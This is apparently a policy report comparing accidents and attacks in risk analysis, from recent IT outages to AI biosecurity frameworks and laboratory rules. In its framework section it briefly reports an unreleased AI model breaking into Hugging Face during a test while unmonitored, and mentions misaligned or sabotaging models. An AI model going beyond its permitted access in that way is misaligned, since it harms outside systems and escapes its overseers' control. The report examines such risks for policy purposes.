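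Cloudflare doesn't say how much time its engineers lost by suspecting an attack. By its timeline, the first errors reached customers at 11:28, and engineers did not concentrate on restoring the old file until 13:37. In between, they treated a failing storage service as the cause and tried measures such as limiting accounts, so they might have been slow even without suspecting an attacker. Still, a team that expects attacks will tend to interpret failures as attacks, and in this case that expectation drew attention away from the company's own recent change.

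American officials had to consider both an accident and an attack in November 2026, when a communications failure led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt flights nationwide. Kovacs (2026) reported in *No Signs of Hacking in FAA Ground Stop* that officials had found no evidence of a cyberattack and that the FBI was looking into a software update. The FAA then found that a newly installed router at a remote site had overwhelmed its network. Berger and Rose (2026) reported in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* that a contractor was replacing old equipment there.

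An ordinary piece of equipment in one place stopped air travel across the country, and nothing suggests that attackers had anything to do with the upgrade. The FAA responded by halting the installation of new routers (Richardson, 2026, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*).

### The outages of November 2026

The FAA failure was one of several within about a week. Microsoft 365, which includes email and office software, failed on 12 November. Customers of Chase, a large American bank, had trouble accessing their money, Apple's payment and storage services went down, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost a network it uses for classified communications.

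Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a newspaper report that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately given members of Congress the same explanation for the outages. They said banks and agencies were using AI models to search their own systems for security flaws, and that hurried fixes for the many flaws found had temporarily overwhelmed those systems. The newspaper report relies on three unnamed sources. If it is accurate, these outages were accidents that fear of attackers helped cause, on a larger scale than the Cloudflare outages.

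The NSA attributed the failure of its classified communications network to "routine maintenance", according to ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and other sources linked it to the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, as CBS News reported in *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Both descriptions can be true, since patching is maintenance. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*.

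There is no good reason to blame the Microsoft outage on security work. In its post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) attributed the outage to a hidden defect in the version of Windows that runs its email service. The defect made servers freeze under heavy load. Load was high because planned maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from another Microsoft service had moved onto the same machines, and it was the busiest time of day in North America. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) dates the defect to an update four months before the outage. Microsoft has not described that update as a security fix.

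| Outage | Immediate cause | Link to protection against attackers | Main source of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | New detection rule made Falcon read past the end of a list | Direct | The company |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Database change produced an oversized file | Fairly close, since the file served bot detection | The company |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Engineers switched off a testing tool | Direct | The company |
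| Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026 | Hidden defect under heavy load | None shown | The company |
| FAA, 13 November 2026 | New router overwhelmed the network | None shown | The FAA |
| NSA, November 2026 | Patching of PHP flaws | Direct, if the officials are right | Officials' statements |

Clayton told a congressional committee that there was no indication the November outages were related (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). The surge in patches could still explain them, because the same cause can make separate accidents more likely at different organisations.

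Bank executives also have a motive for blaming the patches, because a wave of flaws made urgent by someone else's AI is a more comfortable explanation than years of underspending on old systems. John Cosgrove, who runs a security advisory firm, told reporters that banks had pursued efficiency and lower costs and had built up a "technical deficit" that the new pace of change exposed. If he is right, patching was the trigger and neglected maintenance was the underlying cause, as with the unrepaired camera at Y-12.

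### How much testing to skip

The number of fixes has risen so fast that failures would probably have become more common even if everyone had been as careful as before. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. Suppose each fix has a one in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of causing a serious outage at a given organisation, independently of the others. The chance of at least one outage from a month's fixes is then about 1.7% with 170 fixes and 13% with 1,400. A rise in outages alone is therefore not evidence that people have become less careful.

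However, Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at a security company, says emergency patches are going into core systems within hours, often without the full testing cycle. Microsoft has more testers than most companies, but its September security updates still broke functions including remote access to computers, and it had to issue an emergency repair (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft Rushes Emergency Windows 11 Patches After Record Patch Tuesday*).

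Most software flaws are never exploited, as far as anyone knows. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 100,000 publicly disclosed in 2026, of which 1,363, or about one in 73, were known to have been exploited. An organisation that could predict which flaws attackers would exploit could take its time testing nearly all its other patches.

It usually can't tell, and the figure is low partly because attackers gain less from a flaw that most targets have quickly patched, and partly because some exploitation goes unnoticed. Patching late can be very expensive, as the ransomware attack that stopped Jaguar's factories for five weeks showed, whatever flaw or mistake let the attackers in. So the figures support sorting patches by urgency, as Bressers recommends, more than slowing them all down.

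Accepting an outage is sometimes the sensible way to prevent an attack. On 30 April 2026, staff at a Pennsylvania State University computing centre found that their machines were vulnerable to an attack known as Copy Fail. They could fix this only by restarting the machines. Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026) records that they did so at once, which killed every job that researchers were running. The outage was not an accident, since staff chose to reboot the cluster. It would still be hard to classify in a database that requires a root cause, because the reboot involved no fault and no attacker had yet done anything.

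## What risk models and theories of organisations predict

Risk models put accidents and attacks on one scale so that managers can compare them. For example, a manager deciding how quickly to install a security patch has to weigh the risk of an outage against the risk of an intrusion. Theories of organisations describe how people react to the protections managers buy, because those reactions can cancel part of the benefit.

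### Two formulas

The usual measure of risk is expected harm, meaning the average harm per year over a long period. For accidents:

accident risk = accidents per year × harm per accident

An accident that happens once in 20 years and kills 40 people has a risk of two deaths a year. The formula for attacks needs another term, because an attempt can fail:

attack risk = chance of an attempt in a year × chance that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

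An attack with a one in ten chance of being attempted each year, a 20% chance of success and 100 deaths if it succeeds also gives an expected two deaths a year. Analysts often call these three terms threat, vulnerability and consequence. The US Department of Homeland Security has used their product to set priorities for protecting infrastructure, and *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defends this kind of analysis.

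Engineers can often estimate accident rates from records, because thousands of similar pumps have run for decades and studying a pump does not change how it behaves. But attackers change their behaviour in response to being studied, as Ezell and colleagues accepted.

### Attackers who choose when and where

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that the formula can mislead because it treats its three terms as unrelated. In an invented example, an attack on a site would succeed 5% of the time on nine nights in ten, and 50% of the time on the tenth, when the site is short of guards. The average success rate is 9.5%, but an attacker who waits for a night with too few guards succeeds 50% of the time.

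A change that raises one term can also lower another. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) points out that a more dangerous strain of a bacterium would do more harm but be harder to obtain, and might provoke a stronger public health response. The data needed to estimate the chance of completing each step of a biological attack do not exist, so analysts rely on expert judgement.

Attackers choose places as well as times. If a site has three ways in, where attacks would succeed 5%, 5% and 50% of the time, an attacker who picked at random would succeed 20% of the time. One who had studied the site would choose the third and succeed 50% of the time. Strengthening the first two would not reduce this attacker's chance of success, while bringing the third down to 5% would cut it tenfold. Accidents differ because fixing any weak pipe reduces the total chance of a leak.

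Engineers' diagrams reflect this difference. A fault tree traces how small failures combine into a large one, and an attack tree traces how the steps of an attack combine. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) explains that when several routes lead to the same harm, fault trees use the chance that at least one of them happens, while attack trees use the chance that the attacker's best route succeeds.

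Brown and Cox (2011) show in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* how a defender who ignores what attackers can learn may spend money badly. In their example, an attacker can strike target A or target B. Both sides believe an attack on A would succeed 30% of the time and one on B 60% of the time. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target well, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or protect both partly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000.

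The simple formula favours protecting B, the more promising target. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then strikes B. Otherwise the attacker turns to A and succeeds 30% of the time. Protecting only B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while partially protecting both saves 576,000, only about 7% more. Partial protection also limits the worst case to 200,000 deaths, whereas protecting only one target could leave a million people dead if the attacker strikes the other.

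Records of past attacks can mislead too. In another of their invented cases, attacks of type A had succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, which made type A look like the priority for defence. But elite attackers had nearly always used type A, while ordinary attackers had mostly used type B. Within each group, type B worked better. Elite attackers succeeded 91% of the time with type B and 50% with type A, and ordinary attackers 10% and 5%. Blocking type A would therefore push elite attackers towards the method that worked better for them.

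Ezell objected that such toy examples do not show what happens in a full analysis, and that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that one counterexample disproves a general claim, and that analysts cannot allow for facts they do not have. Both answers are sound, but they do not show how often the formula goes wrong in practice. Some real offenders are also badly informed. A thief who steals a van without knowing that it carries a radioactive source behaves much more like a random hazard than like the attacker in these examples.

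Cox instead proposes a two-level model, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the least harm. Brown and Cox also recommend spending more on resilience, meaning a system's ability to keep working or recover quickly after any disruption. This requires less guessing about attackers and also helps after accidents. The portable pumps that American nuclear plants keep on site, for example, should help in both cases.

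### Backups and guards

Backups add much less protection against attackers than against accidents. Suppose a plant has two independent backups, each of which fails once in 100 demands, so that both fail by accident once in 10,000. Suppose also that one demand in 1,000 comes from an attacker who has an even chance of disabling every backup. Both backups then fail about six times in 10,000 demands, and attackers cause five of those failures. A third backup beside the other two would make total failure by accident a hundred times rarer but lower the overall figure only to about five in 10,000. If the third backup were in another building and this halved the attacker's chance of success, the figure would fall to about 2.5 in 10,000.

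Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, extended this reasoning to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce, and gave three reasons.

Sagan used the term common-mode error for a single fault that defeats every backup. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose all of them, but more likely to have one catch fire and bring down the plane. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because any one of them may secretly work for the attackers. If each guard had a one in 1,000 chance of being such an insider (an invented figure), a force of 10 would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one, and a force of 100 about 10%.

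The other reasons concern honest guards and their managers. People tend to make less effort when they expect colleagues to deal with a problem, which Sagan called social shirking. Organisations may also take more risks because they feel well protected, which Sagan called overcompensation.

To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that other assumptions give very different results. In the table, a force succeeds if at least one guard does. The last column shows Bunn's case of guards who are 10% effective alone but grow more confident in numbers, so that each guard's effectiveness rises by a fifth with each new colleague until there are ten guards.

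| Guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 5% | Guards gain confidence in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | Over 99% | 99% |

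Sagan's version predicts that six guards are useless, which is hard to believe given how many sites employ far more. But Bunn had no public data to show which of the other curves is right. Interviews with American guards after 2001 gave some evidence for both sides. Some guards were working longer hours, and the rush to hire may have weakened background checks. Others felt so outnumbered that they expected to run from a real attack, so reinforcements might have made them more likely to fight. A larger force also makes it easier to require two people for sensitive tasks.

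Bunn also thought that a single percentage was the wrong measure, because guards who can defeat three attackers may lose to ten. He proposed measuring how performance changes with the number of guards in force-on-force exercises, and wanted people independent of the guard force to design them. The NRC's current plan to let plants run their own exercises would make that independence harder to achieve.

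In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three reasons in a computer simulation and found support for two. When officials in the model saw a gap in security, they hired more guards, but the capacity to supervise guards stayed the same. Infiltration became easier, and security rose for a while, then fell before reaching the target. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not make the policy backfire, though it left the system more exposed to insiders. The simulation used no data from real sites, and the reversal depends on the assumption that supervision capacity stays the same. A site that hired supervisors along with guards might avoid it.

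Other specialists questioned the comparison with engineering backups. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) thought Sagan's idea of redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security and preferred to start from a risk analysis. A spare pump can do the whole job of the pump it replaces, but one guard usually cannot stop an attack alone. This is a good objection to Sagan's arithmetic, but insiders and complacency remain dangers, and more guards would not have fixed the broken camera at Y-12.

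### Choosing what to buy next

Even an accurate comparison of two risks does not settle where to spend additional money. Suppose accidents cause 10 expected deaths a year and attacks 100, and a fixed sum could pay for any one of the following measures (all figures are invented).

| Measure | Expected deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|
| Halve deaths from accidents | 5 |
| Cut deaths from attacks by 2% | 2 |
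| Cut deaths from attacks by 10% | 10 |
| Cut deaths from both by 5% | 5.5 |

In this example, attacks kill ten times as many people as accidents, but spending on attack prevention saves more lives than halving accident deaths only if it cuts attack deaths by more than 5%. The better choice can change as spending continues. If each further sum halved the remaining accident deaths, the second would save 2.5 lives and the third 1.25. Spending the third sum on preventing attacks would then save more lives, even if it cut attack deaths by only 2%, which is 2 lives.

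The figures for attacks are also much less certain. The 2% cut would save 10 lives a year if attacks cause 500 deaths, but the 10% cut would save only two if they cause 20. Attackers may also switch targets. If half the deaths prevented by the 10% cut happened at another target instead, the cut would save five lives, the same as halving accidents.

Managers often rank possible measures and buy from the top of the list until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, explains that this can miss the best combination when the benefit of one measure depends on which others are in place. Suppose a fence would save six lives, extra guards five and a spare pump four, but the fence and guards together would save only seven because they mostly stop the same attackers. A manager who can afford two measures and follows the ranking would buy the fence and guards,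 although the fence and pump would save ten.

### Analysing safety and security together

William Young and Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, argue in *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013) for analysing accidents and attacks together. They shift attention from the threat to the weaknesses in a system that let a threat cause a loss. Defenders usually know little about who might attack them, but they can change their own system. Removing a weakness also prevents attackers nobody had thought of from using it.

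STPA-Sec is the security version of Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In both methods, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each control, they ask what would happen if somebody failed to use it, used it when they should not, used it at the wrong time or stopped too soon. Finally, they look for possible causes, and STPA-Sec adds deliberate ones at this step.

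A reactor operator might fail to open a cooling valve because a gauge shows a normal temperature. The gauge may be broken, or an intruder may have falsified the reading. The reactor overheats either way, and a second gauge on a separate circuit could reveal either problem. An analyst who started from a list of known hacker groups might never examine the gauge.

*Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Leveson, 2020) proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security. Under that definition, neither is the same as reliability, since a system can cause harm while every part works as designed. For example, CrowdStrike's delivery system worked properly when it sent out the faulty file.

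Several objections concern what may be lost by analysing safety and security together. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes a separate Chinese term for security. It argues that joint analysis depends on keeping the two ideas distinct. A security flaw may defeat the argument that a machine is safe, but not every security flaw is a safety problem.

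According to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), STPA-Sec has a gap of this kind because it treats security problems mainly as threats to safety. Analysts who use it may therefore miss problems such as the theft of confidential data. Counts of lost user hours can miss the same problems.

Intent also matters more than Young and Leveson's approach suggests when managers decide how much to spend. Knowing why a gauge gave a false reading may not help operators cool the reactor, but it helps managers predict whether it will happen again. Brown and Cox point out that attacks, unlike pipe breaks, can be deterred, for instance by publicising strong protection.

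*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) proposes a compromise in which safety and security specialists each keep their own analysis and coordinate the two. The specialists differ in working methods, language and professional outlook, so a single shared analysis could be hard to carry out well. The compromise's success would depend on regular contact between the teams, which the IAEA's advisers also recommended for regulators.

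### Tests of joint analysis

The best test of a hazard analysis method would be to compare the dangers it identified with the failures and attacks that followed over the system's life. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) recommends such studies as one way to judge hazard analysis. Most of the available tests instead rely on the number of problems analysts find or on expert opinion.

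Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, asked 21 students to apply STPA and two older methods to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that prevents aircraft collisions. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took novices longer. The experiment covered only safety. In a separate comparison on wireless software updates for cars, STPA-Sec identified more hazards than the CHASSIS method, but CHASSIS was better suited to tracking how information moves through a system. Neither result shows that the extra findings would have prevented harm.

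Many other joint methods combine fault trees and attack trees. Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 methods and tried to model the same locked door in each. Locking the door keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. In one mathematical method, the door could satisfy both requirements only if a fire and a burglary never happened at once, a condition that fails if a burglar starts a fire. The survey found no large case studies and concluded that the interaction between safety and security was "still ill-understood". Four years later, *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) still cited a finding that no model represents this interaction precisely.

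Fault trees and attack trees are hard to combine partly because they usually measure different things. Fault trees mostly use probabilities, while attack trees may also include an attacker's costs and skills. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) argues against reducing these measures to one number. Its method instead finds the best trade-offs, such as an attacker's highest chance of causing a failure at each cost.

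Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, built software that generates combined trees automatically and tried it on a small drone. The software searched about 272,400 published software flaws and found 77 that could contribute to the failures under study, finishing in about 15 minutes. To combine flaws with mechanical faults, it converts the estimated chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days into a constant rate of exploitation, so a 10% chance becomes an average of one exploitation every 285 days.

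This conversion treats attackers as if they struck at random, which Brown and Cox warned against. Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree on how to combine random failures with deliberate attacks, and advise using the results only to compare different set-ups of the same system. Of the seven researchers they asked for views, six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable and the other six were neutral. The group was small, knew more about safety than security, and rated applicability before hearing how the software combines the trees.

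Two other recent studies rely on constructed cases. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) offers a statistical model of how safety and security failures in connected cars depend on each other, but tests it only in simulations. *Safety Graph* (2026) analyses an example of an industrial plant in which a reactor could rupture. Models that left out the operators' safety response showed no route from a cyberattack to the rupture. Adding the response revealed one, because the operators' safety checks brought a computer online that the attacker could then reach. The remedy was to isolate that computer from the rest of the network during the checks. This is good evidence that analysing safety and security separately can miss conflicts between them, but one constructed example cannot show how common those conflicts are.

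## How AI biosecurity divides its attention

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. On biological harm, these frameworks deal almost entirely with people who want to make a weapon. The main AI laws also focus mainly on attacks, although the EU's rules mention accidents. Rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens cover accidents as well as theft and misuse, so the imbalance is mostly in AI policy.

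### What the companies test for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two biological thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could give people with basic technical training meaningful help ("uplift"), compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a regulated or new threat without human help once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI describes the danger at High as more frequent "terror events".

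Before releasing a model at High capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what people ask and vetting users. It also requires security against model theft. It would halt development of a model at Critical capability until it had specified adequate protections. OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for misaligned models, which cause harm on their own. It has no similar plan for a well-meaning scientist who follows a model's bad advice and contaminates a laboratory.

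This gap follows partly from how OpenAI chooses which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and most laboratory accidents fall far short of that. An accident that started a pandemic would be severe enough, but laboratories could cause one without AI, so the risk might not count as new.

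Terrorism with known pathogens was also possible before AI, but it qualifies as new because OpenAI includes outcomes that AI makes cheaper or puts within reach of more people. Accidents could arguably qualify for the same reason if AI led inexperienced people to attempt work that only specialists could do before.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places biological risk under "misuse", which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. Its main biological threshold applies to models that give people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 Google added a lower threshold for models that create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm. The lower threshold covers only attacks, though it would also have suited accidents well, since they usually do less harm than the worst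 attacks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make individual users or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Read literally, that includes accidental harm. For new weapons, the argument has to cover only "threat actors". The protections Anthropic lists for both kinds of weapon are meant to stop weapons. They include filters that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users and rewards for people who find ways around the filters.

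Some of these protections should reduce accidents too, since an amateur who gets no help with a dangerous experiment may never attempt it. At the higher threshold, Anthropic also plans to advise governments on early detection and response for the most worrying threats, and better detection would help against an outbreak from any source.

AI companies do prepare for unintended harm when their own models might cause it. Google has thresholds for misalignment, and Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage after someone directed them towards it "either deliberately or inadvertently". In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, partly because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that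 OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This apparent accident happened on a computer network, so it gives little reason to expect new rules on laboratory accidents.

### What the laws require

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to manage "catastrophic risk". A California State Assembly analysis of the bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A biological incident counts only if a model gives expert-level help to create or release a weapon. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), written by Americans for Responsible Innovation after the bill became law, summarises the risks the law covers as weapons attacks, autonomous crime and loss of control.

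Developers must publish their frameworks and risk assessments and report major incidents. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, said developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state.

Suppose a company's scientists follow faulty instructions from an AI model, and a pathogen escapes and kills 60 people. The death toll would pass SB 53's threshold, but the accident would probably fall outside the biological part of the definition because nobody made a weapon. The part on autonomous conduct probably would not cover a robot's mistake either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules, describes such conduct as acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, and a careless spill would not be any of these.

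METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework that lists the risk of enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents". The wording almost certainly comes from the EU's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, because METR says the sample draws mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, and OpenAI's governance framework uses the same phrase.

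So far the word "accidents" seems to have changed little in practice. OpenAI's examples under that heading are lower barriers for "malicious actors" and greater impact from weapons or dangerous materials. Its risk tiers for biology are based on how much a model helps people develop weapons and threats, and the middle tier is worded almost identically to the High threshold. A model that made laboratory accidents much more likely, without helping anyone create a threat, could therefore stay in the lowest tier.

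The word could matter more after an accident. The EU requires providers of the most capable models to report incidents, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). A provider that learned its model had contributed to a serious laboratory accident would find it hard to argue that the code didn't cover accidents. But it might never learn of the accident. OpenAI expects to hear of incidents through automated monitoring, its employees, users, regulators and the press, and a laboratory embarrassed by a spill has little reason to tell its AI provider.

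| Text | Biological harm covered | Do its biological provisions name accidents? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Help with creating known or new threats | No | Safeguards against misuse and theft before release |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "Attacks or accidents" | Yes, but the tiers measure help with weapons and threats | Assess and reduce risks; investigate incidents |
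| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Production of known or new weapons | No | Protections against misuse and theft; published risk reports |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Use of models by threat actors | No | Review of remaining risk before outside release |
| EU code of practice | "Attacks or accidents" | Yes | Assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Expert-level help with a weapon | No | Publish a framework and risk assessments; report incidents |

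### How laboratory rules treat accidents

Laboratories work under older rules that give much more attention to accidents. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. *Catching bugs*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that anyone who works with them must register with one of two federal agencies and accept inspections for both biosafety and biosecurity. The programme resembles the NRC in covering both.

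IAPS counts at least ten organisations whose licences the programme has suspended or revoked since the early 2000s, and infers that some laboratories would take more risks without it. The inference is reasonable, but ten cases in about two decades are weak evidence about accidents. The count does not separate safety faults from security faults, and a suspended licence shows that a laboratory broke the rules but not how much harm would have followed.

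The programme also covers only listed pathogens and toxins, and amateurs who never register will not report their own accidents. A plain count of reports would ignore severity, as the IAEA's tallies do. The record wasn't designed to show whether AI makes accidents more or less common, which is what AI companies would most need to know.

Biological rules reached this balance differently from nuclear rules. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), governments developed today's frameworks for managing biological risk partly in response to attacks, such as those by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax attacks in the United States, and partly in response to natural outbreaks such as bird flu and COVID-19. These frameworks are meant to reduce both accidental and malicious harm. Rules prompted partly by attacks thus also brought some protection against accidents, as the B.5.b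 measures did at American nuclear plants.

Given these rules, it may be sensible for AI companies to concentrate on misuse and leave accidents to laboratory inspectors. Inspectors can examine a freezer, a ventilation system or a training record, whereas an AI company sees only what its users type. This argument is weaker if AI brings in people whom inspectors never visit, or changes laboratories faster than the rules change.

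### What AI changes in the laboratory

AI could raise the number of accidents by increasing the amount of laboratory work. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a year and one in 500 leads to an accident (all these figures are invented). It will average two accidents a year. If AI lets it run 10,000 experiments and also halves the accident rate, it will average ten. The rate would have to fall to one in 5,000 to keep the average at two.

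Automation could plausibly cut the accident rate greatly. In a self-driving laboratory, software plans the experiments and robots carry them out, so fewer people handle dangerous material. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes safety controls for such laboratories, including decontamination steps that the system enforces, handling rules for each material, and robots that clean themselves between operations. A well-designed system will not start the next experiment until a robot has done the cleaning that a tired technician might skip.

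However, software errors repeat. If the cleaning instructions are wrong, every run may be contaminated until somebody notices, just as CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed millions of computers. Self-driving laboratories might therefore have fewer small accidents but a greater risk of large ones, and an average accident rate would not show that change.

People will also keep working near the robots. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a plan for the field's next two years, lists the hazards of people working close to equipment and dangerous materials, and of AI systems whose objectives differ from those of their users. It also explains that automation makes experiments easier for people who want to do harm as well as for legitimate researchers. The field's earlier plan mentioned only intellectual property and liability, both briefly. The people building these laboratories therefore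 seem to have been late to consider both accidents and attacks.

Some self-driving laboratories take orders over the internet, which gives intruders a way to send commands to the robots. A detailed log of every action would help investigators trace a contaminated batch or an intruder's instructions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes current controls on AI-run laboratories as weak and recommends logs that nobody can alter, isolated environments for AI systems and human approval at safety-critical stages.

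Human approval works only if people have time to think. If a laboratory ran 1,000 experiments a day and each needed one minute of review, the reviews would take almost 17 hours. Staff would probably start approving everything, much as the guards at Y-12 came to treat alarms as routine. Reviewers are more likely to pay attention if only the few most dangerous steps need their approval.

AI companies have begun to measure how much laboratory work their models can do. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test that Sequitur Research ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. To show how much of the work it could do without help, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on the results. The simulation could also provide evidence about accidents if graders recorded each step that would have exposed a worker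 or broken containment.

*Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in science, warns that autonomous laboratories could increase the risk of both accidents and misuse, but it gives no measured rate for either. Until laboratories publish accident rates for robotic and ordinary work, nobody can say whether automation makes biology safer overall.

### GovAI's agenda

GovAI argues that policymakers and researchers should pay more attention to biosafety, and rests its case on three observations.

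- Laboratory accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of harm, in legitimate research and in illicit weapons programmes.
- AI is increasing both the ability to do advanced biological work and the number of people attempting it, which may raise the total risk of accidents.
- AI may spread such work to more "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and newcomers without biosafety training, whose intentions are harmless or unclear.

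People planning an attack through a weapons programme may first release a pathogen by mistake. That release would count as an accident if the test is whether harm was intended, but the most direct way to prevent it would be to stop the programme.

The second observation depends on the accident rate as well as the amount of work, which is probably why GovAI writes that the risk "may" rise. The point about grey zone actors is the strongest of the three, because laboratory inspectors may not know these people exist and a company that checks its users for signs of malice may find none in them.

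GovAI also stresses that many protections guard against both accidents and attacks. Tracking dangerous materials and limiting access to them mainly protect against theft, but also keep untrained people away. Safety training and near-miss reports mainly prevent accidents, but also make it easier to spot someone working outside the rules.

GovAI proposes four priority measures. The first would require a biosafety certificate, or a similar assurance, from anyone who wants access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities or to other controlled tools. Some companies already restrict such models. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a scheme that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model. A company that already checks whether applicants are trustworthy could, at little extra cost, also ask whether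 they can do the work safely.

The requirement would not cover people who use models that anyone can download. It might also push some small laboratories towards those models if certificates were expensive or slow to obtain.

GovAI also wants a central registry of incidents and near misses involving AI and biology, with agreed categories. It would build on existing systems such as the Federal Select Agent Program but include more organisations and cover work done with AI. Like ENISA's database, the registry would make it possible to compare causes, but only if its categories clearly separated accidents that AI contributed to from those it did not, such as a scientist dropping a tube after asking a chatbot for a method. Near misses would be especially useful because they should greatly outnumber serious accidents.

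The third measure is for insurers, grant-makers and investors to consider biosafety standards when they decide whom to support. This could reach private companies that do not depend on government grants, but hobbyists may have no insurer or investor. Insurers have reason to prevent ordinary accidents because they pay for them. They have less reason to prevent a pandemic, since the damage would far exceed what any policy covers.

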